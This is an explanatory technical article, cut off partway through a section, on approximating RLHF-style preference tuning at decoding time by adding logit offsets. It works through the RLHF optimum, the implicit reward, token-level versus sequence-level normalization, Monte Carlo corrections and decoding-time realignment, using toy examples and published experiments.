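# Approximating preference tuning of language models by adjusting logits at decoding time

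## What preference tuning aims at and why a logit offset could reproduce it

Preference tuning is a stage of language model training that adjusts the model's weights using people's judgements of which responses are better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The procedure is expensive because developers must collect comparisons, train more than one model, and start a new run whenever they want the result a little stronger or weaker.

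Some methods approximate the text a preference-tuned model would produce without changing the model's weights. They add a correction to the scores the model gives each possible next word during generation. *Drift* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is meant to fit a model to individual users from 50 to 100 examples each, because a tuning run for every user would be too expensive. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (Cohen, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) is meant for organizations that can reach a model only through an interface that lets them adjust its scores. Mathematically, a correction that reproduces the ideal result of RLHF exactly always exists, but it is hard to compute.

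### Tokens, logits and softmax

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A neural network condenses the prompt and the response so far into a vector, and a matrix then turns that vector into one number for every token in the vocabulary, as *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) sets out. These numbers are the logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

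probability of token v = exp(logit of v) / (sum of exp(logit of u) over all tokens u)

To generate text, the software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the response and runs the model again, stopping when it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response is therefore the probability of its first token, times that of its second token given the first, and so on.

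A logit offset is a vector of numbers, one per token in the vocabulary, added to the logits at one step of generation. Raising a token's logit by log 2 doubles its probability relative to every token whose logit is unchanged. The offset changes the distribution only if its entries differ, because adding the same number to every logit multiplies all the weights by a common factor, which cancels when they are normalized.

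A toy model makes the formulas easier to follow. Its vocabulary has two tokens, a and b, and every response is two tokens long, so the only possible responses are aa, ab, ba and bb. Before tuning, the model gives each token probability 1/2 at both steps, so each response has probability 1/4.

### From comparisons to a tuned model

RLHF usually starts from a model that developers have already fine-tuned on good demonstrations. This is the reference model, written π_ref. In the pipeline that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe, the developers sample two responses to the same prompt from it and ask people which they prefer. On many such comparisons they train a reward model, a network that gives a prompt x and a response y a single number r(x, y). The Bradley–Terry model links these numbers to the choices people make:

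probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)))

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two rewards. A one-unit difference predicts that people will choose the higher-reward response 73% of the time, and a two-unit difference predicts 88%. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the overall level of the reward for a prompt.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the weights to raise the reward, with a penalty for drifting away from the reference model. For a prompt x, the objective is to find the distribution π over responses that maximizes

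J(π) = (average of r(x, y) over responses y drawn from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over responses y drawn from π. The coefficient β is the penalty per nat of divergence.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that without the KL penalty the best possible distribution puts all its probability on the highest-reward response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Suppose the toy responses have rewards of log 9 ≈ 2.20 for aa, 0 for ab, and log 6 ≈ 1.79 for both ba and bb. Maximizing reward alone yields a model that only ever writes aa. In real models the reward is also an imperfect proxy, so a small β carries a further risk. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) explains that the tuned model barely departs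 from the reference when β is too large, and that when β is too small it overfits the reward and loses abilities such as staying coherent and on topic.

### The RLHF optimum

The objective looks as if it would need a search, but it has an exact solution, for which Rafailov and colleagues give a short derivation. Both terms are averages over responses drawn from π, so they combine into one:

J(π) = average of [ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

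Next, take out a factor of −β and move the reward inside the logarithm, using the fact that r/β is the log of exp(r/β):

J(π) = −β · average of log( π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ) )

The denominator is now almost a probability distribution over responses. It fails only because its values do not add up to 1. Call their sum Z(x), and divide by it:

Z(x) = sum over all responses y of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

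π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Putting π_opt into the previous line leaves a KL divergence and a constant:

J(π) = −β · KL(π ‖ π_opt) + β · log Z(x)

The second term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when its two distributions are identical, so the only maximizer is π = π_opt. This RLHF optimum is the reference model's distribution with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

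With β = 1, the weights in the toy model are 9, 1, 6 and 6, and Z is their average under the reference model, 5.5. The optimum gives aa a probability of 9/22 ≈ 0.41, ab 1/22 ≈ 0.05, and ba and bb 6/22 ≈ 0.27 each. This raises the average reward from 1.45 to 1.88, with a divergence of 0.17 nats from the reference model. A model that always writes aa would have a higher average reward, 2.20, but its divergence would be 1.39 nats. It would therefore score 0.81 on the objective, compared with 1.70 for the optimum.

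Korbak and colleagues read this formula as Bayes' rule, in which the reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the RLHF optimum is the posterior. For example, if β is 1 and r is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive, the optimum is exactly the distribution of the reference model's texts given that they are inoffensive. On this reading, tuning is variational inference, which searches the distributions a network can represent for the one closest to the posterior. Methods that intervene during generation correspond to the other classical approach, which draws samples that resemble the posterior without representing it in new weights. Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian reading gives little help with practical choices such as the size of β. It does give a reason to think that decoding could replace training, since both approximate the same distribution.

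Neither can use the formula directly, because Z(x) is a sum with one term for every possible response. The toy model has four terms, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens give about 10^470. Estimating the sum from samples is possible in principle but takes a lot of compute, and the exponential makes it harder. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 as their default, and at that value one extra unit of reward multiplies a response's weight by e^10, or about 22,000. A few high-reward responses that the reference model hardly ever writes can therefore dominate the sum, and an ordinary sample will miss them.

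### The implicit reward

For comparing two given responses, however, Z(x) is irrelevant. Taking logarithms of the optimum and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to a reward changes neither the preferences it predicts nor the optimum it leads to, so we can drop the term. The remaining term, β times the log-ratio between the tuned model and the reference model, is the implicit reward. Anyone who can read the two models' probabilities can compute it for any response. In the toy model, the implicit rewards are 0.49 for aa, −1.70 for ab and 0.09 for the other two. Each is 1.70 below the original reward, so the differences between the rewards are unchanged.

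In direct preference optimization (DPO), Rafailov and colleagues put this implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry formula, where the unknown Z(x) cancels, to express the probability of each human choice in terms of the language model's probabilities. They then train the model's weights to make the observed choices likely, using an ordinary classification loss and no separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

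The implicit reward can also be used outside training. If the reference model gives every response some probability, any other model is the RLHF optimum for its own implicit reward. *EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) applies the formula to a model whose prompt has changed but whose weights have not, and treats the resulting log-ratio as the reward corresponding to the new prompt. This is legitimate but close to a tautology, because a log-ratio always encodes some reward. Even for a tuned model, that reward may not be the one implied by the annotators' choices, since tuning runs can miss the optimum.

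### The exact offset

Everything so far concerns whole responses, whereas a model generates one token at a time. To get from one to the other, let s be a partial response, and let sv be the same partial response with the token v added. Define the soft value of s as

V(s) = log of the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's continuations of s

where r is the reward of the finished response. For a response that is already complete there is nothing to average, and the soft value is just r/β. For an empty response it is log Z(x).

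How likely is the RLHF optimum to produce a response that begins with s? Add up π_opt over all responses with that beginning. Each term contains the factor π_ref(s), the reference model's probability for the rest, and exp(r/β)/Z. Summing over the ways to finish the response turns the last two factors into an average, so the total is

π_opt(begins with s) = π_ref(s) · exp(V(s)) / Z(x)

The same formula holds for sv. Dividing the one by the other gives the probability of the next token, and Z(x) cancels:

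π_opt(v | s) = π_ref(v | s) · exp( V(sv) − V(s) )

In logarithms, then:

log π_opt(v | s) − log π_ref(v | s) = V(sv) − V(s)

If we add to each candidate token's reference logit the soft value after the token minus the soft value before it, V(s), and then apply softmax, we get exactly the next-token distribution of the RLHF optimum, π_opt. This result is central to the whole family of methods. Cohen and colleagues prove that sampling tokens this way, one after another, yields whole responses with exactly the probabilities π_opt gives them. The offset is unique except for a constant added to all tokens. V(s) is the same for every candidate, so we could leave it out, but keeping it means the new probabilities already add up to 1.

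*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives the same identity from reinforcement learning. It shows that β times a token's log-ratio equals the reward for that token plus the change in value from before the token to after it, where value is β times the soft value. RLHF gives a reward only at the final token, so for every earlier token, β times the log-ratio is just the change in value, which reflects expectations about the rest of the text.

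For mathematics problems, Cohen and colleagues use a reward of 0 for a correct final answer and minus infinity for a wrong one. The exponential is then 1 or 0 for any β, and the soft value is the log of the probability that the reference model, continuing from this point, reaches the correct answer. In this special case, a token's offset is how much appending it changes that log-probability.

In the toy model, the soft values are log 5.5 ≈ 1.70 for the empty response, log 5 ≈ 1.61 after a, and log 6 ≈ 1.79 after b. At the first step, the exact offset is therefore −0.10 for a and +0.09 for b, and the probability of a falls from 0.50 to 0.45. It falls even though the best response begins with a, because the worst response does too and the reference model is equally likely to produce either. After a, the second step has offsets of +0.59 for another a and −1.61 for b, which makes the probabilities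 0.9 and 0.1. After b, the offsets are zero. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives the optimal distribution. For example, the probability of aa is 0.4545 × 0.9 ≈ 0.41.

Cohen and colleagues take a shortcut by adding one fixed vector to the logits at every step. They show that this recovers the optimum if the exact offsets follow the same pattern across tokens after every prompt and partial response. The shortcut fails in the example above because the pattern changes, with token a needing an offset of −0.10 at the start, +0.59 after an a and 0 after a b. In general, the right correction depends on everything written so far and on everything the reference model might write next.

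The uncomputable sum Z(x) therefore remains in another form, as a soft value for every candidate token at every step. Estimating these values by brute force, with ten sampled continuations for each of 50,000 candidates, would take half a million continuations to choose a single token. To avoid this, some methods train a model to predict soft values from rewards. Others use the log-ratios between an already tuned model and its reference model, which by the identity above are the exact offsets for the tuned model's implicit reward. Adding these log-ratios at full strength to the reference model's logits only reproduces the tuned model, so the more useful applications amplify them, combine them or move them to another model. The offsets are then no longer guaranteed to be exact, partly because normalizing at every token is no longer the same as normalizing once over whole responses. Every method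 can be judged by how well the vector it adds estimates V(sv) − V(s).

### What counts as matching RLHF

A claim that a decoding method "matches RLHF" is ambiguous, and the evidence it needs depends on what its authors mean.

Papers that say a decoding-time method approximates preference tuning may mean that the method samples from the RLHF optimum. This is the clearest standard, and the derivations above concern only this one. In the toy model, one can check it by listing the four responses. Nobody can compute the optimum's probabilities for a real model, so such claims rest on proofs and small artificial cases.

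They may instead mean that the method produces the text that a model would produce after actual training. This target differs from the optimum because, as Liu and colleagues stress, the formula for the optimum solves a maximization over all distributions, while training searches only those that a particular network can represent and may not find the best of them. They do not expect their decoder to match a retrained model perfectly. When the two differ, the decoder could be closer to the optimum. Agreement with the trained model still matters to a developer who follows their suggestion to try many values of β at decoding time and then retrain only at the promising ones.

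Or they may mean that the method earns as much reward as the tuned model. Experimenters can measure this easily, and it establishes the least about the distribution. The toy model that always writes aa earns more reward than the RLHF optimum and is nothing like it. Reward is also the currency of the guarantee that Cohen and colleagues prove for their fixed vector. For rewards between 0 and R, they show that the average reward rises above the reference model's by at least

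(variance of the reward / R) · (1 − exp(−R/β)) − R · ε · √(T/8)

where the variance is that of the reference model's responses to one prompt, averaged over prompts, T is the length of the response in tokens, and ε bounds the distance between the vector and the exact offset at any step. The first term is a gain that the RLHF optimum itself is sure to deliver. The second is the price of the approximation, and it grows with length. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the variance cannot exceed 1/4, so for a response of 800 tokens the bound promises an improvement only if ε is below 0.025, measured across the entire vocabulary. Few practical offsets are likely to be that accurate. A method may well do better than its worst-case bound, but whether it does is then a matter for experiments.

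## When adding logits token by token gives the right distribution over responses

A token-by-token decoder takes a tuned model and its reference model, multiplies each token's log-ratio by a strength λ, adds the result to the reference model's logits, and applies softmax. In principle, one could instead multiply the log-ratio of each complete response by λ, reweight the reference model's distribution by the exponential of the result, and normalize once over all responses, which gives the sequence-level target. Liu and colleagues prove that if the tuned model is the RLHF optimum for β, the sequence-level target is the RLHF optimum for β/λ. The target is therefore the distribution the token-by-token decoder ought to produce. The decoder applies the same reweighting but normalizes at every token, which usually gives a different distribution over responses.

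### The normalizer identity

For a partial response s, write g(v | s) for the offset that the decoder adds to the logit of token v. With one pair of models this is λ times the token's log-ratio, and methods that combine several tuned models add up several such terms. The decoder draws its next token from

π_tok(v | s) = π_ref(v | s) · exp(g(v | s)) / n(s)

where the normalizer n(s) is the sum of π_ref(v | s) · exp(g(v | s)) over all tokens v. To get the probability of a whole response y, multiply these expressions along its length. The reference probabilities multiply to π_ref(y), the offsets add up to a total G(y), and the normalizers multiply to a product N(y):

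π_tok(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(G(y)) / N(y)

The sequence-level target has the same numerator, but it divides every response by the same constant C:

π_seq(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(G(y)) / C

Combining the two gives

π_seq(y) = π_tok(y) · N(y) / C

Since the probabilities on the left add up to 1, C is the average of N(y) over responses drawn from the decoder. The two distributions are therefore the same if and only if N(y) is the same for every response the decoder can produce. The individual normalizers can vary from token to token, as long as their product is the same for every response.

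The identity also gives the size of the mismatch:

KL(π_tok ‖ π_seq) = log C − (average of log N(y) over the decoder's responses)

Multiplying N(y) by the same constant for every response changes both terms by the same amount, so the divergence stays the same. The divergence depends only on how N(y) varies between responses. When that variation is small, the divergence is about half the variance of log N(y).

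### When the two coincide

With one pair of models, a strength of 0 leaves the reference model unchanged, and a strength of 1 gives the tuned model. In both cases, as with the exact offset, the decoder's scores add up to 1 before normalization, so every normalizer is 1.

Adding logits also gives the right distribution over one-token responses, at any strength. There is a single normalizer, and it depends only on the prompt, not on the token the decoder draws.

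A less obvious case needs three assumptions: every response has the same length, the reference model draws each token independently of the earlier ones, and the reward is a sum of terms, one for the token at each position. The RLHF optimum then also draws its tokens independently, so a token's log-ratio depends only on the token and its position. The normalizer at each position is the same whatever tokens came before, so the product of the normalizers is the same for every response. Real text violates all three assumptions. Adding logits token by token then fails to match the RLHF optimum because the normalizers depend on what the model has already written.

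The direction of the error depends on the strength λ. With one pair of models, n(s) is the average of (tuned probability / reference probability)^λ over tokens drawn from the reference model. Since the average of the ratio itself is 1, Jensen's inequality implies that n(s) is at least 1 when λ is above 1 and at most 1 when λ is between 0 and 1. At strengths above 1, every point in a response where the two models disagree therefore multiplies N(y) by more than 1. Compared with the sequence-level target, the decoder gives too little probability to responses that pass through many such points, or through a few where the disagreement is severe.

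Length matters for the same reason. If every step contributed a factor of 1.01, N(y) would be 2.7 times as large for a 200-token response as for a 100-token one. The ratio of the longer response's probability to the shorter one's would then be 2.7 times as large under the sequence-level target as under the decoder.

### A two-token example

Suppose we keep the toy model's uniform reference model but change the rewards so that exp(r/β) is 1 for aa, 3 for ab, and 2 for both ba and bb. The average is 2, so the RLHF optimum gives the four responses probabilities of 1/8, 3/8, 1/4 and 1/4. Suppose also that tuning has found this optimum, and a developer now wants the result of tuning at twice the strength.

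The ratios of tuned to reference probability are 0.5, 1.5, 1 and 1. The sequence-level target is found by squaring these ratios, multiplying each square by 1/4, and dividing by the total, 1.125. The decoder works one token at a time. At the first token, the tuned and reference models both give a and b probability 1/2 each, so both log-ratios are zero and doubling them changes nothing. After an a, the tuned model gives 1/4 to another a and 3/4 to b. The squared ratios are 0.25 and 2.25, and multiplying them by the reference probabilities of 1/2 gives 0.125 and 1.125. The decoder divides these by their sum, 1.25, to get 0.1 and 0.9. After a b, both log-ratios are zero again and the normalizer is 1.

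| Response | Reference | Tuned (λ = 1) | Sequence-level target (λ = 2) | Decoder (λ = 2) | N(y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.056 | 0.050 | 1.25 |
| ab | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.500 | 0.450 | 1.25 |
| ba | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.222 | 0.250 | 1 |
| bb | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.222 | 0.250 | 1 |

Multiplying the decoder's probabilities by N(y) and dividing by 1.125 restores the target in every row.

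The whole error occurs at the first token. The target starts with token a 56% of the time and the decoder 50%, but the two agree on what follows either token. At the original strength, the endings after a have weights of 1 and 3, and those after b have weights of 2 and 2. Both pairs average 2, so the tuned model favors neither first token. Doubling the strength squares the weights, which raises the average to 5 after a and 4 after b, so the target favors a. The decoder cannot recover this from the tuned model's first-token probabilities, because they reflect only the average weight in each branch and not how much the weights vary.

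At λ = 2, the divergence is only 0.006 nats. At λ = 10, it is about 1 nat, because the target gives the best response, "ab", a probability of 0.97, while the decoder gives it just under 0.50. The decoder can't exceed 0.50 at any λ, since it always chooses its first token by a fair coin flip. For λ between 0 and 1, the error is small and has the opposite sign. At λ = 1/2, for example, the target starts with "a" 49% of the time, compared with 50% for the decoder.

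Researchers have long known of a related problem in sequence models called label bias. Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2019), in *An Empirical Investigation of Global and Local Normalization*, describe it for models that condition on only part of their input at each step. Such models favour steps with few plausible continuations and are less able to revise earlier decisions when later input contradicts them. The toy decoder cannot revise its earlier decisions either. Once it has drawn its first token, normalization forces the probabilities of all the endings after that token to sum to the token's own probability, however good those endings are.

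### The mismatch in real text

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a larger example in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*. They prompted the small model GPT-2 with "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" to find completions that are likely after both prompts, such as physicists who also wrote books. They generated 200 completions and scored each in two ways. The local score multiplies the two next-token distributions and normalizes at every step, as a logit-adding decoder does. The global score multiplies the finished completion's probabilities under the two prompts and normalizes once.

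The local score gave relatively too much probability to completions like "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan." A word such as "a" is a likely way to begin after either prompt, so it scores highly at the first step, even though no particular completion that starts with it is very likely. Chan and colleagues then scored the same completions after a prompt that states the intersection directly, "My favorite physicist and author is". The correlation with these new scores was 0.96 for the global scores and 0.09 for the local scores, and the latter is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

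This shows that the mismatch can be large even in completions of a few words. The case is also unusually favourable to the global score, because the two prompts lead the model to different predictions from the first token and the authors chose the task to expose the problem. A tuned model and its reference model, by contrast, usually agree about most tokens.

### How large the gap is for tuned models

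Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, measured the gap using models tuned with reinforcement learning. Their method takes a weighted sum of several tuned models' log-ratios to predict the result of training on a new reward. Starting from a small reference model, Qwen3-0.6B, they trained separate models on simple rewards that a program can compute from the text, such as vocabulary diversity or readability. They then defined new rewards as weighted mixtures of these and trained a model directly on each mixture to compare with the prediction.

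They compared the decoder with the sequence-level target for three such mixtures, of two, four and eight rewards. They used a strength of 1 and a higher strength to make up for different log-ratios partly cancelling when averaged. In each setting, they drew 64 responses to each of 16 prompts from the decoder. The identity implies that weighting each response by its N(y) turns this sample into an approximate sample from the sequence-level target.

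Uneven weights make such a sample less informative than an evenly weighted one of the same size. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It equals the number of responses if all weights are equal and falls towards 1 if a single response dominates. The results below give it as a share of the responses drawn. The last two columns give each distribution's KL divergence from the directly trained model as a share of the reference model's divergence from that model, so lower is better.

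| Rewards combined | λ | Gap between decoder and target (nats) | Effective sample size | Decoder's distance from the trained model | Target's distance from the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.29 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.10 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.48 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.59 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 2.72 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

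The gap widens with the number of models and with the strength, but reweighting changed the reward by at most 0.03 standard deviations in either direction. More surprisingly, the exact sequence-level target was further from the trained model than the decoder was in all six settings, and the difference was statistically significant in five. Hamidieh and colleagues conclude that normalizing at every token is not what limits their method on these models.

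That conclusion is fair, but it doesn't show that the decoder is closer to the RLHF optimum, because the experiment compares both distributions with a trained model rather than the optimum. The trained model may not match the optimum for the nominal β, since the training runs lasted only 28 steps and the algorithm rescales each reward by its spread among the responses to a prompt. The sequence-level target is exact for the reward that the combined log-ratios imply, but it need not match the result of an imperfect training run.

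In the toy example, a training run at half the original penalty might learn the right second token after each beginning but never learn to prefer a at the start. The trained model would then have exactly the decoder's distribution, and correcting the decoder would move it away from that model. Early tokens are plausibly harder to learn, because the reward arrives only at the end and many later choices affect it. Whether training failed in this way in the *PoEM* runs is an open question.

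The evidence is also limited because the six settings share the same prompts and draw on the same pool of tuned models, so they are not independent. In the last row, the effective sample size is 0.11 of the total, which means that 64 responses carry about as much information as seven. The responses were at most 96 tokens long, whereas a model reasoning through a mathematics problem may write thousands of tokens, each with its own normalizer.

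How fast the gap grows with length depends on the models. In *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) study this for pruning, the common practice of discarding unlikely tokens at every step. Pruning adds 0 to the logits of the tokens it keeps and minus infinity to the rest, so n(s) is the total probability of the kept tokens. They prove that the divergence grows in proportion to the maximum length for some language models, and that it never exceeds that length times log(1/p), where p is the smallest share of probability that pruning keeps at any step. If pruning always keeps at least 90% of the probability, the divergence over 100 tokens is at most about 10.5 nats.

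Their experiments also suggest that exact normalization can make text worse. They tested four Pythia models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. They scored the output with MAUVE, which automatically measures how closely a body of text resembles human writing (higher is better). When the largest model kept only the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability, normalizing at every token scored 0.51 and normalizing once, globally, scored 0.11. The globally normalized text was shorter, less coherent and more repetitive.

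Gareev and colleagues give several reasons, and the identity makes two of them easy to see. Every normalizer here is at most 1, so their product tends to shrink as a response gets longer, and the sequence-level target favours short responses. A model in a repetitive loop also gives its next token very high probability, so pruning removes almost nothing, N(y) stays high, and the target favours the loop. Both are faults of the target itself, which ranks the surviving responses by their probability under the base model, a poor guide to quality. A target that reweights responses by a good reward should be less prone to these faults. If the reward is flawed, however, sampling from its exact optimum will reproduce the flaws more faithfully than a rough approximation would.

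### Correcting the decoder

A developer who wants the sequence-level target can get closer to it by using more computation. The simplest correction is importance weighting, which samples M complete responses from the decoder, weights each by N(y), and picks one at random in proportion to the weights. Computing the weights takes almost no extra work, because the decoder already computes every n(s) when it applies softmax. As M grows, the distribution of the chosen response converges to the target.

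M, the number of samples, may have to be impractically large. Chan and colleagues cite a theorem by Chatterjee and Diaconis that the M needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence of the target from the distribution that supplies the samples. Hamidieh and colleagues report the divergence in the opposite direction, so their figures give only a rough idea of M. A gap of 2.72 nats would suggest on the order of e^2.72, or 15, samples, which is practical. If the gap grew in proportion to length, a response ten times as long would need on the order of e^27, or several hundred billion.

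Gareev and colleagues used a variant called independent Metropolis–Hastings. It repeatedly draws a proposed response y′ from the decoder, which replaces the current response y with probability N(y′)/N(y), or with certainty if that ratio is above 1. They drew 500 proposals for every response they kept. The quality scores changed sharply over the first ten proposals and settled after about a hundred.

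Sequential Monte Carlo spreads the correction over the response instead of leaving it to the end. It extends M partial responses, called particles, in parallel. At each step it draws one more token for every particle from the decoder and multiplies that particle's weight by n(s). When the weights become too uneven, it resamples by drawing M particles from the old ones in proportion to their weights, then makes the weights equal again. Resampling tends to copy particles with high weights and drop those with low weights, so more computation goes to responses that are likely to matter. Chan and colleagues resample when the effective sample size falls below 90% of M. They also prove that the token-by-token decoder is the best source of new tokens in the limited sense that it gives the smallest variance in each weight update.

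Resampling helps only if a particle's weight so far is a good indication of its final weight. In the toy example it isn't, because all particles have equal weights after the first token, and the factor of 1.25 for those that began with "a" is applied only at the second token, which is the last. Sequential Monte Carlo then has no advantage over ordinary importance weights. In a longer response, resampling may even eliminate all particles with a beginning that pays off much later, before their weights rise.

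The method has nonetheless improved results on tasks with checkable answers. Chan and colleagues used ten particles to combine pairs of prompts or models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on tasks that included school mathematics, sorting words and writing database queries. When they combined the models by multiplying probabilities, runs that approximated the sequence-level target more closely mostly put more probability on correct answers, except on multiple-choice questions. In the *PoEM* measurement, by contrast, a better approximation brought no gain. Chan and colleagues wanted correct answers, however, and responses that are likely under both models or prompts tend to be correct. Hamidieh and colleagues wanted to match one particular trained model, whose distribution differed from the sequence-level target.

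Liu and colleagues note that running a tuned model beside its reference model already doubles the time and memory needed for decoding. With ten particles, each position in the response takes twenty model evaluations instead of one. Running the particles in parallel saves time but not computation. That may be acceptable for a quick preview of a training run, but serving a model to the public this way would soon use more computation than the training it was meant to avoid.

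A similar bias arises when software forces a model to follow a grammar, such as that of JSON, a standard format for structured data. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual method blocks any token that would immediately break the rules and renormalizes over the others. This does not give the model's distribution over valid outputs, because the method ignores how likely each permitted token is to lead to a valid ending. It can even keep opening brackets until it has no room left to close them.

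Dang and colleagues address this by improving the distribution that supplies the tokens. They train a hidden Markov model, a much simpler kind of sequence model, to imitate the language model. Because it is simple, they can use it to compute the probability that a partial output will end up valid, and they adjust each choice of token using this probability. It corresponds to the chance of reaching a correct answer in Cohen and colleagues' mathematics problems, so its logarithm is an estimate of the soft value. They found that sequential Monte Carlo then needed far fewer particles to approach the target on function calls, database queries and sentences with required keywords.

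## Decoding-time realignment: changing the strength of tuning without retraining

Developers have to set β before training, so they usually find a good value by training with several different values. Decoding-time realignment (DeRa), which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2024, needs only one training run. It mixes the logits of the tuned model with those of its reference model, and changing the mixing weight λ approximates the effect of retraining with a different β.

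### Why mixing two models changes β

Suppose the tuned model, written π_β here, is the RLHF optimum for a reward r and a coefficient β. A developer wants the optimum for the same reward and the coefficient β/λ. Before normalization, that optimum gives each response the weight

π_ref(y|x) · exp(λ · r(x, y)/β) = π_ref(y|x) · [ exp(r(x, y)/β) ]^λ

The rearrangement that gave the implicit reward also gives the quantity in square brackets:

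exp(r(x, y)/β) = Z(x) · π_β(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

Substituting this introduces a factor of Z(x)^λ, which is the same for every response and therefore cancels when we normalize. The result is

π_{β/λ}(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)^(1−λ) · π_β(y|x)^λ / C(x)

where C(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses. The reward no longer appears, so a developer who has the two models needs neither the reward model nor the preference data.

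The two-token example from the previous section confirms this. Halving β squares the weights of the four responses, giving 1, 9, 4 and 4. Dividing each by their sum gives exactly the sequence-level target for λ = 2.

Computing C(x) still requires summing over every possible response, so DeRa applies the formula one token at a time. This introduces the normalization error described in the previous section unless λ is 0 or 1.

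### The decoder and its cost

DeRa is the token-by-token decoder with a single tuned model and its reference. Adding λ times the log-ratio to the reference logits amounts, apart from a constant that softmax ignores, to a weighted sum of the two models' logits:

mixed logits = λ · (tuned logits) + (1 − λ) · (reference logits)

Each token takes a forward pass through both models, so decoding takes about twice the usual time and memory. Liu and colleagues also tried averaging the weights of the two models, which needs only one pass per token, but the averaged model performed worse.

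In return, a developer can change the strength of the tuning for each user or prompt. Lowering λ weakens all of the tuning proportionally, including the model's refusals of harmful requests.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

When λ is between 0 and 1, both models' weights are positive and the decoder interpolates, so the log-odds between any two tokens lie between the two models' values. When λ is above 1, the reference model's weight is negative and the decoder extrapolates, so the log-odds fall outside that range wherever the models differ.

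Suppose only two tokens are plausible at some point in a response, and the reference model picks the less likely one 1% of the time and the tuned model 5%. The decoder picks it 2.3% of the time at λ = 0.5, 22% at λ = 2 and 97% at λ = 5. If the tuned model is the exact optimum, the shift from 1% to 5% is enough to calculate what a much smaller β would produce, apart from the normalization error. If it is not, the log-ratio contains errors, and λ multiplies those too.

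### Agreement with retrained models

Liu and colleagues first tested DeRa with a reward defined by an explicit rule. They fine-tuned T5-small, a small text-to-text model, to summarize news articles from the XSum dataset, then trained it at β = 0.1 with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward was 0 for summaries with lengths from 40 to 50 and −1 for all others. At matching strengths, DeRa and models retrained from scratch earned similar rewards and produced similar distributions of summary length. For both, the length reward increased as λ rose, but a judge model chose their summaries over the reference model's less often. A developer using DeRa could have spotted this flaw in the reward without further training runs.

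Their main experiment used T5-Large and the TL;DR dataset of Reddit posts, with a reward model trained on human comparisons of summaries. Starting from a model tuned at β = 0.1, they set λ to 0.5, 2/3, 1, 2, 5 and 10, which corresponds to values of β from 0.2 down to 0.01. For comparison, they trained a separate model at each β. Google's PaLM 2 judged which of two summaries was better for each of 1,000 test posts, with the order of the summaries randomized.

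DeRa's win rates tracked those of the retrained models, even at values of λ above 1. In both cases, a smaller penalty than the original β gave better summaries. With DPO instead of reinforcement learning, DeRa did better with a larger penalty than the original, and its performance again correlated with that of the retrained models.

A decoder can match the target's win rate without matching its distribution. In the two-token example, ba and bb have the same reward. If a decoder matched the target for λ = 2 except that it always wrote ba in place of bb, it would have the same average reward as the target, and the same win rate with any judge that decides by reward. But its divergence from the target would be 0.31 nats, about fifty times that of the actual decoder.

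Liu and colleagues found signs of such a difference in the summarization models. They took pairs of summaries that people had compared and measured how often each model gave the preferred summary a higher average log-probability per token. DeRa and the retrained models scored similarly at small λ, but the gap widened as λ grew. Identical distributions would have had identical scores, so the gap shows that the distributions differed, even where the win rates agreed. It does not show which was closer to the RLHF optimum. It also does not show how much the difference matters in practice, since the test uses fixed summaries that the models might never generate.

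Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026) tested interpolation more systematically on image generation in *DeRaDiff*. A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in many small steps, each a draw from a Gaussian distribution. DeRaDiff mixes the Gaussians of a tuned and a reference model at every step, as DeRa mixes next-token distributions. The researchers tuned the image model SDXL at six values of β, from 500 to 10,000, and used each tuned model to approximate the others. They scored the images for 500 prompts with PickScore, a reward model trained on human choices between images.

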